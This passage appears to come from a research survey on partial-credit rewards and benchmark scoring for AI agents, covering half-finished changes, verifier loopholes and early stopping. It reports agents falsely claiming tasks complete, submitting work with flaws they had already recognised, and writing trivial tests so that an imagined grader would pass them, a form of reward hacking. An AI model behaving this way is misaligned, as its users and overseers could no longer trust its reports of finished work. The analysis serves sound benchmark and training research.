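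Fu and colleagues tested these rewards on artificial arithmetic problems that take different numbers of steps. Here, a language model judged which points each attempt had reached. The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave the right final answer.

| Training reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Binary | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
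| Share of points, paid at the end | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At length 16, rewarding points at the end helped a great deal, unlike in AppWorld, probably because the binary reward left more room for improvement. With the binary reward alone, the AppWorld agents learned to finish most of the 168 test tasks, while the arithmetic model learned almost nothing at this length. Crediting each segment was best on the two longer sets and slightly worse than the binary reward on the shortest.

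Partial credit did not always prevent models from stopping early. On very hard mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues trained one model with a limit of 8,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt and another with a limit of 4,000. The 8,000-token model learned to guess an answer and end its reasoning early. When both models could use 16,000 tokens, the 4,000-token model did better.

With 4,000 tokens, the model never reached a correct answer in training, so all its reward came from intermediate points. Fu and colleagues suspect that 8,000 tokens made a correct answer barely possible, which created an incentive to rush. They did not test this explanation directly, but the comparison suggests that a length limit can encourage guessing even when the reward includes credit for partial progress.

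### Milestones for agents that operate a screen

An agent that taps and types on a phone screen may have no checks for its intermediate steps either. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to derive milestones, such as "Search button clicked", from a successful attempt. If the agent later finds a better route, the language model revises the list. Their method, ADMIRE, compares a description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if the texts are similar enough.

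In a successful attempt, ADMIRE gives extra credit only to the steps that match a milestone. In a failed attempt, it gives every step credit equal to the fraction of milestones reached, plus a bonus for steps that match one. An agent that reaches two of three milestones and then stops would therefore earn 2/3, before weighting, for the step in which it stopped. Under ProCredit, declaring completion after the same progress would have a return of 0.

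Performance fell more when Zheng and colleagues removed the flat credit for failed attempts than in any of their other tests of the method's parts. They did not report how often agents stopped early, so the credit's effect on early stopping is unknown.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real Android apps, a model with seven billion parameters completed 32.8% of tasks before training. It completed 39.7% after training with a binary reward, 36.2% with a reward for each step based on a model's judgement, and 44.0% with ADMIRE. On the hardest tasks, the binary reward lowered success from 14.3% to 9.5%, while ADMIRE raised it to 19.0%. Those percentages match three, two and four successes out of 21, so the results for hard tasks are weak evidence by themselves.

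ADMIRE cannot help with a task until the agent has succeeded at it once, because it takes its milestones from a successful attempt. Its text matching is also weaker evidence of progress than a check on the app's data, since an agent can click the search button but search for the wrong thing. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared ways to measure progress on simulated websites, including checks on the data behind the site, a language model's judgement, and visible changes such as clicks and form edits. The data checks tracked final success much more closely than the other two.

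## How benchmarks score a half-changed environment

A check on an app's data can show how much of a task an agent has done, but not whether the user is better off. Suppose a customer wants to move a flight from Monday to Tuesday, but the ticket cannot be changed, so the agent has to cancel it and book a new one. The agent cancels Monday's flight, fails to book Tuesday's, and stops. Some benchmarks would score this attempt above doing nothing, even though the customer now has no flight.

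### Four scoring rules

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulate a small software company where agents browse internal websites, write code and message colleagues played by a language model. Each of the 175 tasks has checkpoints worth a set number of points. The partial score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

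An unfinished task therefore scores at most 0.5. The best agent in their tests, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged a partial score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed.

The formula averages the binary reward and progress, so it gives partial work twice the relative weight that Ma and colleagues do. In the earlier example, it would score the safe policy, which never finishes, higher than the risky one unless the risky one finished at least a third of the time.

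Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, test customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The score is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

- The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome.
- The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needs, such as the amount of a refund.

Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can score 1 and still break the rules, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same check of the final database and describes it as the standard way to report τ-bench results, although the check doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation.

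AppWorld counts a task as complete only if every test passes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes the tests for a task in which the agent must request money from coworkers who have not paid for a dinner. The tests compare the new requests with the expected ones, look at which database tables changed, and check that the agent did not edit or delete any existing request.

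*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) gives credit for milestones, events that should happen during a conversation. For each milestone, the scoring program finds the best-matching turn, respecting any required order, and gives the match a similarity from 0 to 1. The score is the average similarity over all milestones. A task can also have minefields, events that must not happen, and any match with one reduces the score to 0.

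In one attempt that Lu and colleagues describe, GPT-4o spent most of its turns sorting out the phone's settings and ran out before finishing the task. It still got credit for the milestones it had reached.

### The cancelled flight under each rule

The table shows the booking example's scores under all four rules. The scores assume that cancelling and rebooking are two equal checkpoints or milestones, that the task has no minefields, and that a missing booking has a similarity of 0.

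| Scoring rule | Agent does nothing | Agent cancels and stops | Agent cancels and rebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, partial score | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| ToolSandbox | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| τ-bench | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AppWorld | 0 | 0 | 1 |

TheAgentCompany and ToolSandbox score the cancelled flight above doing nothing, and the other two benchmarks score them equally. The customer would rank the cancelled flight below doing nothing.

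All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't protect the customer either. Under τ-bench's rule, an agent loses no points by cancelling, however small its chance of rebooking. Suppose that losing Monday's flight hurts the customer twice as much as getting Tuesday's would help. Cancelling first is then worth the risk for the customer only if rebooking succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

A minefield would not easily solve this. It can't forbid cancelling, because the agent also cancels in a correct attempt, and the two attempts look the same just after the cancellation. A minefield would work if the agent had to book the new flight before cancelling the old one, because the task's designer could then forbid any state in which the customer has no flight.

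Changing the checks would also work. Suppose the designer scores the share of these two that pass:

- The customer's only flight is on Tuesday.
- The customer has a flight.

Doing nothing now scores 1/2, cancelling and stopping scores 0, and finishing scores 1. This scoring still gives partial credit, but it ranks the outcomes as the customer would.

A designer who gives credit for leaving things alone has to consider tasks where the agent should change nothing. In some τ-bench tasks, the agent must refuse to cancel a ticket because it is non-refundable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It passed because the database was correct, even though it never explained the refusal to the customer.

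ToolSandbox has a similar problem with tasks that are impossible with the available tools. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 on these tasks and GPT-4o scored 42.0, but on tasks that needed several tool calls they scored 9.5 and 80.1 respectively. Lu and colleagues say the weak models scored high on the impossible tasks because they failed to call tools at all.

### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can do everything the user asked and also change something else. To test whether AppWorld detects such changes, Abrich added errors to correct solutions for 48 tasks.

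AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 attempts with missing or incorrect changes. In 39 of these, the agent's program made only the first of several similar changes, and in 48 it changed nothing but still reported success.

The tests were less reliable when Abrich repeated the last change in a correct solution. In six tasks, built from two templates, they accepted a duplicate payment request or a song added twice to a queue. Repeating the last change also added data in three other templates, but their tests caught it. Abrich then added a test to each of the two faulty templates that counted the new records. These tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct solutions.

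Agents make this kind of mistake without prompting. In 29 of 249 published AppWorld attempts from 2024 in which an agent created a payment request, the agent repeated the call with the same details. All 29 attempts failed the task, so none benefited from the loophole. Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests, so the six accepted duplicates don't show how often AppWorld accepts a wrong result.

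Abrich found a different fault in WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on business software. A script in the page records whether the agent has changed a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases that record. When Abrich ran WorkArena's check once, after submission, it accepted all 36 attempts that filled in an extra field. Checking after every step caught many of these changes, but an agent could still get full reward by filling in an extra text field last.

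ToolSandbox seems more likely to miss unwanted changes because its milestones are matched to particular events. Abrich describes an experiment in which Sun (2026) introduced 110 harmful changes into correct final states from ToolSandbox, AppWorld and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmarks detected 100 of them, and all ten misses were unrequested changes in ToolSandbox. Lu and colleagues provide a check for changes to a chosen database between two milestones, but a task's designer has to include it.

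Asking a language model to judge the attempts may not help much. On AgentHorizon, another benchmark, the judge that was best at finding harmful side effects correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 such attempts, according to Abrich.

### Checks that pass before the agent starts

These gaps also affect training, because developers use the same tests to compute rewards. An agent that creates a duplicate but passes every AppWorld test earns the full reward under ProCredit. The test results are the same with or without the duplicate, so training would neither discourage nor encourage the mistake.

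ProCredit may also give too little weight to unwanted changes that AppWorld does catch. Its progress measure leaves out checks that already pass at the start, so a check that existing records are unchanged would affect only the final outcome reward. This is an inference from Ma and colleagues' definition and Abrich's description of AppWorld's tests, and Ma and colleagues do not discuss it.

The inference doesn't apply to every check for side effects. If a test requires the list of changed tables to match an expected list exactly, it fails at the start because nothing has changed yet, so it counts towards progress. A test that only forbids changes to other tables already passes at the start, so it doesn't count.

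Suppose the alarm task also includes a fourth alarm, Medicine, and a check that the agent leaves it alone. If the agent makes all three requested changes and then deletes Medicine, its outcome reward is 0 but its progress is 1, so ProCredit scores the attempt 0.5. Attempt B, which leaves the Work alarm on but does not touch Medicine, scores only 0.333.

If the other two attempts in the group change nothing, the one that deleted Medicine gets the highest trajectory-level advantage. Deleting the alarm doesn't reduce progress either, so the turn-level credit doesn't penalize that step. A successful attempt would still score much higher, at 1.5, so the problem is greatest when the whole group fails.

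A wrong change reduces progress only if it breaks a check that failed at the start and that the agent has since satisfied. Switching the Gym alarm back on would reduce progress, but deleting Medicine would not.

The same definition would undo the improved scoring of the flight example. Only the check for Tuesday's flight would count towards progress, because the check that the customer has a flight already passes at the start. An agent that cancelled the flight and stopped would then score the same as one that did nothing.

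Including the checks that pass at the start would be a simple remedy. ProCredit rewards changes in progress, so an agent would get no credit for checks that already passed but would lose credit as soon as it broke one. Ma and colleagues' proofs allow progress to start above zero, so successful attempts would still score higher than failed ones.

Abrich reports that another method, Entropy-Preserving RL, already uses the share of all AppWorld tests passed as its training reward. With four equally weighted checks, an agent that made the three requested changes and then deleted Medicine would get 0.75 instead of 1, the same reward as attempt B.

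No published study appears to link partial credit in training to half-changed environments. Ma and colleagues and Pu and colleagues both compared rewards on AppWorld, but they measured how many tasks the agents completed, not what changes the failed attempts left in the environment. Fan and colleagues counted unauthorised changes, but only before and after training as a whole.

Abrich trained no agents but proposes training one on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, with the same amount of computing, and counting the duplicate changes each makes. A similar experiment could compare a binary reward with partial credit by counting how often the agents trained on each leave users worse off than before.

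### Undoing half a change

An agent that can't finish a task could at least undo its changes. Whether it loses credit for doing so depends on when the benchmark measures progress.

ToolSandbox can match a milestone at any turn, so an agent that cancels Monday's flight and later restores it could still keep 0.5 for the cancellation. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) studied this kind of scoring in a small simulated environment. They used a language model to construct attempts that reached a milestone and then reversed it, and paired each with an honest attempt that ended with the same requirements met. A rule that scored each attempt by the highest progress it reached gave the constructed attempts an average of 0.252 more than the honest ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

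They also undid some of the work in 14 partly finished attempts. By definition, the rule based on the highest progress missed all 14 reversals, and the one based on the final state caught them all. Two language-model judges caught 10 and 12.

Scoring the final state is therefore a better measure of progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, replaces the earlier version's pass-or-fail scoring with about 27 checkpoints per task on average, all applied to the final state.

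But partial credit for the final state can also discourage an agent from cleaning up. If TheAgentCompany's checkpoints test only the final bookings, an agent that cancels Monday's flight and stops scores 0.25 under its formula. If the agent restores the flight before stopping, its score drops to 0. Yang, Xie and Xiong would consider that drop correct because the agent lost progress, but once rebooking has failed, restoring the flight is the best thing the agent can do for the customer.

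ProCredit's training reward creates the same incentive. The agent earns 0.25 for cancelling the flight and loses it for restoring the flight. Under a binary reward, restoring the flight does not change the agent's score.

Benchmarks also give agents few ways to undo a change. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited four of them and found no tool for restoring an earlier state. An agent can still reverse some changes with ordinary tools, for example by switching an alarm back on. In τ-bench's airline tasks, it can cancel a reservation and make a new one, but it cannot reinstate the old one.

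Some half-finished changes are permanent. In τ-bench's shop, an agent can exchange items from a delivered order only once, so it must first list all the items to be exchanged. Yao and colleagues describe a GPT-4o agent that exchanged one of two items immediately and could not exchange the other. They attributed 36 failures in a sample of retail tasks to the agent, and in 19% of these it had completed only part of a request with several parts. In one, a customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, but the agent stopped after checking one.

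Databases can prevent half-finished changes with transactions, which save either all the changes in a group or none of them. If the agent cancelled and rebooked in one transaction, a failed booking would leave Monday's flight in place. This would protect the customer, but every failed attempt would end in the same state, so partial credit for the final state could no longer distinguish between them. Grześ's condition for safe shaping had the same drawback.

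Transactions can't cover everything an agent does. Rolling back a database doesn't unsend an email, and two companies' booking systems may not share a transaction. In such cases, the best protection may be to do the steps in a safer order. If the agent books Tuesday's flight first and then fails to cancel Monday's, the customer may pay twice but can still travel. If the two steps are equally weighted checkpoints, TheAgentCompany's formula gives this outcome 0.25, the same score as cancelling Monday's flight and then failing to book Tuesday's, which leaves the customer with no flight.

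Another approach is to check changes before they become permanent. Abrich describes EffectMatch, a system from 2026 that compares an agent's changes with an approved outcome and blocks any that don't match. This could stop the agent from cancelling a flight without a replacement, if it checks both changes together.

Interruptions make half-finished work harder to detect. If the connection fails while an agent is booking a flight, the agent may not know whether the booking went through. Stopping could leave the customer without a flight, and trying again could book two. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) tested agent software by forcing it to stop and restarting it. Some operations happened twice, although all 60 runs reported success.

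### Subtasks in the informatics olympiad

People also adapt their work to partial credit. In the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, each problem is usually worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. An easy subtask might limit the input to ten numbers, while the hardest allows hundreds of thousands. A contestant who can't find a fast solution may write a slow program that solves only the small cases, take the points for those subtasks and move on to another problem.

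This is a sensible way to use limited time, and it resembles an agent that stops early. But the contest differs from the booking example in two ways. Contestants normally get a subtask's points only if their program passes every test in that subtask, so a program that prints a constant and happens to get a few answers right earns little or nothing. The program for small cases also does no damage, because it solves a complete, smaller problem and submitting it doesn't make the larger one harder to solve.

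The alarm task divides similarly, because switching off the Gym alarm is useful even if the Work alarm stays on. The flight change can't be divided between cancelling and rebooking. A designer could give partial credit for finding a Tuesday flight and telling the customer the price, which is useful even if the agent does nothing else. The cancellation would then earn credit only once the customer has a new booking.

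## Long tasks that agents stop before they are finished

On a task that takes hours, an agent usually decides when to submit its work. Graded scores can show how far it had got by then. In several benchmarks from 2026, agents stopped with time left and work unfinished, though it is much less clear why.

### Near misses in the terminal

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, gave 17 models 46 tasks to carry out in a computer terminal, such as repairing a broken data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment. The usual time limit was 90 minutes. At the end of a run, a program scored each of the task's subtasks from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average:

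R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here r₁ is the score for the first subtask and w₁ is its weight. The weights are equal unless the designers wanted the final goal to count for more. Some subtasks are pass or fail, while others give credit for coming close to a target, such as a published measurement. A run passes if R is at least 0.95.

The agent can run some public checks, but these cover only simple examples and carry little weight. Most of the score comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as files with missing values or renamed fields, so an agent can satisfy every public check and still be far from passing.

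Only 50 of the 782 runs passed, and another 491 earned a score of at least 0.05. Li and colleagues sorted 660 failed runs by how they ended. In 518 of these, the agent was still working when time ran out. In 124, it stopped by itself, and software errors ended the other 18. Their totals imply 732 failures, so 72 are missing from this breakdown.

In 14 of those 124 runs, the agent stopped with a score of 0.75 or more, which Li and colleagues call a false finish. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped at 0.92 on a task about speeding up a database.

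Half of the 14 runs came from a single task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer and answers questions in 70 stages from about 600 documents. Seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. An agent could get such a score by answering every stage and making some mistakes, so the missing points may be due more to wrong answers than to unfinished work.

False finishes are also uncommon among near misses. Of the 90 runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95, only 14 ended because the agent chose to stop. When agents chose to stop, they mostly did so much earlier in the work. Kimi K2.6, for example, had an average score of 0.11 when it stopped.

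### Most of the time left unused

On other benchmarks, runs normally end because the agent stops. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent ended 65.6% of the runs itself, after a median of 32% of the time limit. In its last message, it claimed that the work was complete in 86.7% of those runs and mentioned time in only 3.4%.

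They also analysed FrontierSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. Of the 724 runs with complete records, 77.4% ended early, after a median of 53% of the allowed time. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, but nearly all of those that ended early did so soon after the agent submitted work.

The models differed widely on AutoLab. The last two columns rank them by points gained per hour after the first 5% of the time limit. The second-to-last column uses the hours allowed, and the last uses the hours actually worked.

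| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of time used | Rank per hour allowed | Rank per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 7 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 stopped earliest but gained the most while they worked. This is partly because gains come more easily at the start, but the two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period. Stopping early therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is weak.

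An agent's claim that it has finished is harder to judge on AutoLab than on the alarm task, because many AutoLab tasks ask the agent to improve something, such as the speed of a program, and have no fixed finishing point. To find out whether the agents that stopped had more to gain, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at the stopping point but kept going. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

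This comparison is indirect, because nobody made the stopped agents continue, and the runs that kept going may have been more promising in ways the score did not capture. Zheng and colleagues cite one direct test, from the Infrathon benchmark. Its developers told agents that had declared completion to keep working, and the agents' scores rose by 7% to 25%, but only in three selected runs.

The timing of stops suggests that agents stop because they have just submitted something, whether or not it is good. Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task after the same amount of time, and found that an agent was more likely to stop just after submitting a version of its work. Once they took this into account, neither the current score nor recent improvement predicted a stop. On AutoLab, the last version before a stop was the agent's best so far in only 26% of cases, compared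 with 47% for the other versions in the same runs.

About 11% of the stops on AutoLab were unintended. In some, the agent announced its next step and its turn ended. In others, it wrote a command as ordinary text, so nothing ran, or it waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. These failures may have nothing to do with rewards for partial work.

### Cases closed with work still open

Unlike many of AutoLab's tasks, those in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) have a clear end. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent helps a patient get care. In one, the patient needs a new walker, and the agent must find out which insurance plan pays, get a prescription and place the order. The agent can take up to 150 actions and can close the case at any time.

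Fourteen models attempted each case three times. In 1,053 of the 1,974 runs, the agent did not reach all the required outcomes. It closed the case with required work unfinished in 744 of these runs and reached the action limit in 219. In 97% of the early closures, the agent had tried to change something, so most of them probably left the case partly changed.

Reviewers who could not see the results found 717 final summaries in which the agent clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were right 88% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 30%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately, and others settled their differences.

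The agent clearly but falsely claimed to have finished in 233 of the 744 early closures, less than a third. Many summaries listed some work as done and some as still open, so an agent can stop early without misreporting its work. In AutoLab, by contrast, almost every voluntary stop came with a completion claim.

Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a list of steps known to solve each case. The share of runs that reached every outcome and followed every rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. They conclude that these models' main problem is working out which steps to take, not carrying them out.

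Not knowing what to do next is a serious alternative to any explanation based on rewards, because an agent that can't see a next step has little reason to continue. However, the list also told the agents how much work remained, which they normally had to infer. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know how to continue from one that wrongly thinks it has finished.

### Coding agents that solve early and stop late

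Evidence from shorter programming tasks points the other way. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied agents fixing bugs and other problems in existing software. They saved the agent's code changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version to find the first step at which the code was correct. They then counted the steps the agent took afterwards. The agent never saw the test results.

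The table shows results for two models on two benchmarks. The first three columns of figures are medians over successful runs, while the last covers every run that produced a correct fix at some point.

| Model and benchmark | First correct step | Last step | Share of steps after the fix | Correct fix lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 30 | 48 | 35% | 1% |
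| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 38 | 95 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 54% | 8% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern. Across the settings tested, the agents spent about half to two-thirds of the extra steps checking their work, for example by running tests. Some of this checking was necessary because the agents couldn't know that their code would pass the hidden tests, so the number of extra steps is an upper limit on the number wasted.

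An agent that keeps working can also undo a correct fix. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached one, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. Cim and colleagues cite an earlier study of this problem, *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It examined 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions but its final code was wrong. In 97 of them, the agent had written something close to the reference fix and then overwritten or corrupted it.

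An edit counted as "close" if it shared more than half of its text with the reference, which is a loose standard. In five runs, though, the agent's code was at one point identical to the reference. All five versions passed the official tests when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them.

### How agents can stop both too early and too late

These findings are compatible because they describe different kinds of run, and the same agent could produce both. Cim and colleagues can measure extra steps only when the agent reaches a correct fix, so their figures for extra steps leave out runs that stopped before finding one. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Vasudevan and colleagues' figure for early closures covers only runs that fell short.

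Kim and colleagues classified 64 of the failed runs as incomplete fixes, separate from the 97 in which the agent spoiled a nearly correct fix.

The tasks also differ: fixing a bug often means changing one or two functions, while no single edit can solve a legal task with 70 stages. In 38% to 82% of the runs that reached a correct bug fix, the agent's first edit was already correct.

The same habit could therefore cause agents both to keep working after a task is solved and to stop before it is finished. Suppose an agent makes a full attempt at a task, checks it for 16 steps and then stops. If the task needs one edit and the first edit is right, all 16 steps come after the solution. If the task has 40 parts and the attempt covers 30, the agent stops with a quarter of the work undone. In both cases the agent stops when its work passes its own checks, because it cannot see the benchmark's checks.

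This makes early stopping difficult to fix with a simple rule. Telling an agent to stop sooner would save steps on small bugs but make early stopping on long tasks worse. Telling it to continue would reduce early stopping on long tasks, but it would add steps on small bugs and give the agent more chances to break something that works.

### Possible causes of early stops

Partial credit may be one reason agents stop long tasks early. If developers trained an agent on a score like R, GRPO could reinforce stopping at a score of 0.92, just as it could reinforce the early stop in attempt B.

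The timing of stops on AutoLab only partly fits this explanation. Training with partial credit might teach agents to hand something in and then stop. But a binary reward is also given at the hand-in, so it could teach the same habit on tasks the agent can already solve. If agents had learned to weigh the credit they already held against the effort of earning more, they should also stop more often at higher scores, and on AutoLab they did not. There is slight evidence of that pattern on FrontierSWE. When a submission took an agent past the median final score of other models, its chance of stopping in the next step rose by about 7 percentage points, but passing a higher mark had no clear effect.

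The scoring on AutoLab and FrontierSWE gives agents no reason to stop either, because both benchmarks keep an agent's best version and further work can't lower its score. On these benchmarks, an agent would stop to avoid a last step that might undo its earlier work only if it carried that caution over from training.

The experimental evidence is stronger for the effect of rewards that favour short attempts. The discount used by Ma and colleagues made attempts shorter and less successful. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation (2026)* reports a similar result for a length penalty on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of search questions. The penalty cut the average number of turns from 5.41 to 4.66 and the success rate from 29.5% to 22.6%. But one of the paper's own methods, which uses distillation instead of a length penalty, cut the average to 4.93 turns without lowering the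 success rate, which was 29.6%.

A length penalty can make giving up the better choice, even if unfinished work gets no reward. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, each further step subtracts 0.01, and the agent needs 50 more steps to have a probability p of succeeding. Continuing adds p − 0.5 to the expected reward and stopping adds 0, so the agent does better to stop whenever p is below 0.5.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is a rare case in which the developer of a widely used coding agent describes such a penalty. It measures an attempt's length x as a weighted sum of its text, tool calls and turns, and subtracts

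C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q control how the penalty grows. Each added unit of length raises the penalty by about (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the increase per unit at x = 99 is a tenth of what it is at the start. Cursor chose this shape to make the agent quick on easy requests while letting it work longer on hard ones. The slowing growth weakens the incentive to abandon a long task but does not remove it, because the penalty depends on an attempt's length and not on whether it succeeded.

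Cursor also penalises the agent when it leaves items on its to-do list unfinished. This discourages one visible kind of early stop, though an agent could also avoid the penalty by not writing a list.

*FrogNano (2026)*, which trains a small coding agent, applies its length penalty only to successful attempts, so every failure earns 0 regardless of length. In the example above, continuing would then be worth 0.5p, which is always more than the 0 for stopping. *FrogNano* also drops groups in which every attempt earns the same task reward, including the all-success groups where Ma and colleagues' discount had its strongest effect.

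An agent may also stop because it mistakenly believes it has finished. Li and colleagues favour this explanation for the false finishes they report, and it fits a benchmark whose hardest tests are hidden. It also fits BABA-Bench, where the agent never sees the list of required outcomes.

Agents sometimes stop even after finding flaws in their work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks, which ran from forming a hypothesis to writing and reviewing a report. An AI judge that agreed well with human experts then checked the runs for 45 kinds of failure. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw during its own review and submitted the report without fixing it.

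In one run, the agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. The agent correctly called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but still opened the abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. It handed in the work without retraining the network, which would have been an obvious next step.

Fei and colleagues separately categorize premature termination, which they define as giving up at the first sign of difficulty in running an experiment. It was much less common, and together with two other kinds of failure to change a plan, it made up about 3% of all recorded failures. They note that the agents had limited time and text, so they can't rule out that pressure from these limits caused some of the stops.

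The last possible explanation is that agents guess how someone will grade their work and do just enough to pass. Yuqian Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes seeing this while training and evaluating coding agents. An agent would consider in its written reasoning which tests the evaluation was likely to run, then write a couple of easy tests and declare the task done as soon as they passed.

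Fu borrows an extreme example from MONA, a Google DeepMind project on reward hacking. An agent has to write a test and then a function that passes it. Its test checks only that the function returns an empty list when given an empty list, and the function it writes always returns an empty list.

Fu doesn't consider the early stops reward hacking in the usual sense, because the agent doesn't tamper with tests or write expected answers into its code. By the broader definition used here, they could still count. According to Fu, forcing the agent to continue in a loop or giving it better examples to imitate helped a lot, but the problem tended to get worse in larger models.

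This is one practitioner's account, and it gives no counts or comparison between rewards. Fu attributes the behaviour to agents catering to an imagined grader, but also says that why it happens "is still unclear". One finding Fu cites fits this explanation poorly. OpenAI found that training a model only for capability raised how often it mentioned being evaluated from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, which are more like coding tasks.

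An agent's written reasoning about a grader is still useful evidence of what the agent was considering just before it stopped, but it can't show which reward taught the agent to reason that way. If the easy tests were enough to pass, training with a shallow grader would reward this habit as much under a binary reward as under partial credit.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

All these benchmarks test finished models, and developers have mostly not published the rewards they used to train them. Comparing models such as GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 therefore can't show how partial credit affected their behaviour.

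An experimenter could instead train copies of one model with different rewards. Half of the copies would get a binary reward, and the other half would get a reward equal to the pass fraction. Within each half, some would have no length penalty, some a penalty on every attempt, and some a penalty only on successful attempts. Training each of these six versions three times would take 18 runs.

The starting model should already complete some of the tasks. Otherwise, every attempt would fail in most groups, and any difference in stopping between the two models might only reflect that one had learned and the other had not.

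The experimenter could test the other two causes on the trained models by changing the information the agent has. The table shows the results expected under each cause.

| Change | Cause it tests | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the pass fraction instead of the binary reward | Partial credit | More early stops on tasks the model could finish |
| Penalise the length of every attempt | Pressure to be brief | More early stops, but fewer if the penalty covers only successes |
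| Tell the agent how many checks still fail | Misjudged completion | Fewer early stops |
| Tell the agent that hidden tests cover every requirement | Guesses about a shallow grader | Fewer early stops and more thorough checking |

It is important to tell the agent only how many checks failed, because describing them would also tell it what to do next. The list of steps in BABA-Bench had this problem.

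For each version, the experimenter should count early stops, false completion claims and the steps taken after the work was already correct. Counting only early stops would favour a reward that taught agents never to stop. The experimenter should also refuse a random sample of the stops and let those agents continue. If an agent then finishes the task, it was able to do so when it tried to stop, but if it makes no progress, it probably stopped because it was stuck.

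A smaller version could use WebShop, a simulated online shop that already gives partial credit. *VH-GPO* (2026) sets out its score for a purchase:

s = (type match) × (matching features + matching options + price match) / (requested features + requested options + 1)

The price match is 1 if the product is within the customer's limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer asks for a jacket with three features, in a certain size and below a certain price. A jacket of the right type that lacks only one of the features scores 4/5, or 0.8. *VH-GPO* reports this score when evaluating its agent but trains the agent on a binary reward, which is 10 for a perfect match and 0 for anything else.

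Training a second copy on s, with everything else the same, would provide the missing comparison. A WebShop attempt ends when the agent buys something, so the experimenter could count how often each copy bought a jacket that scored 0.8 when the shop still had a perfect match and the agent had steps left to find it.

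## Coding agents that report unfinished work as finished

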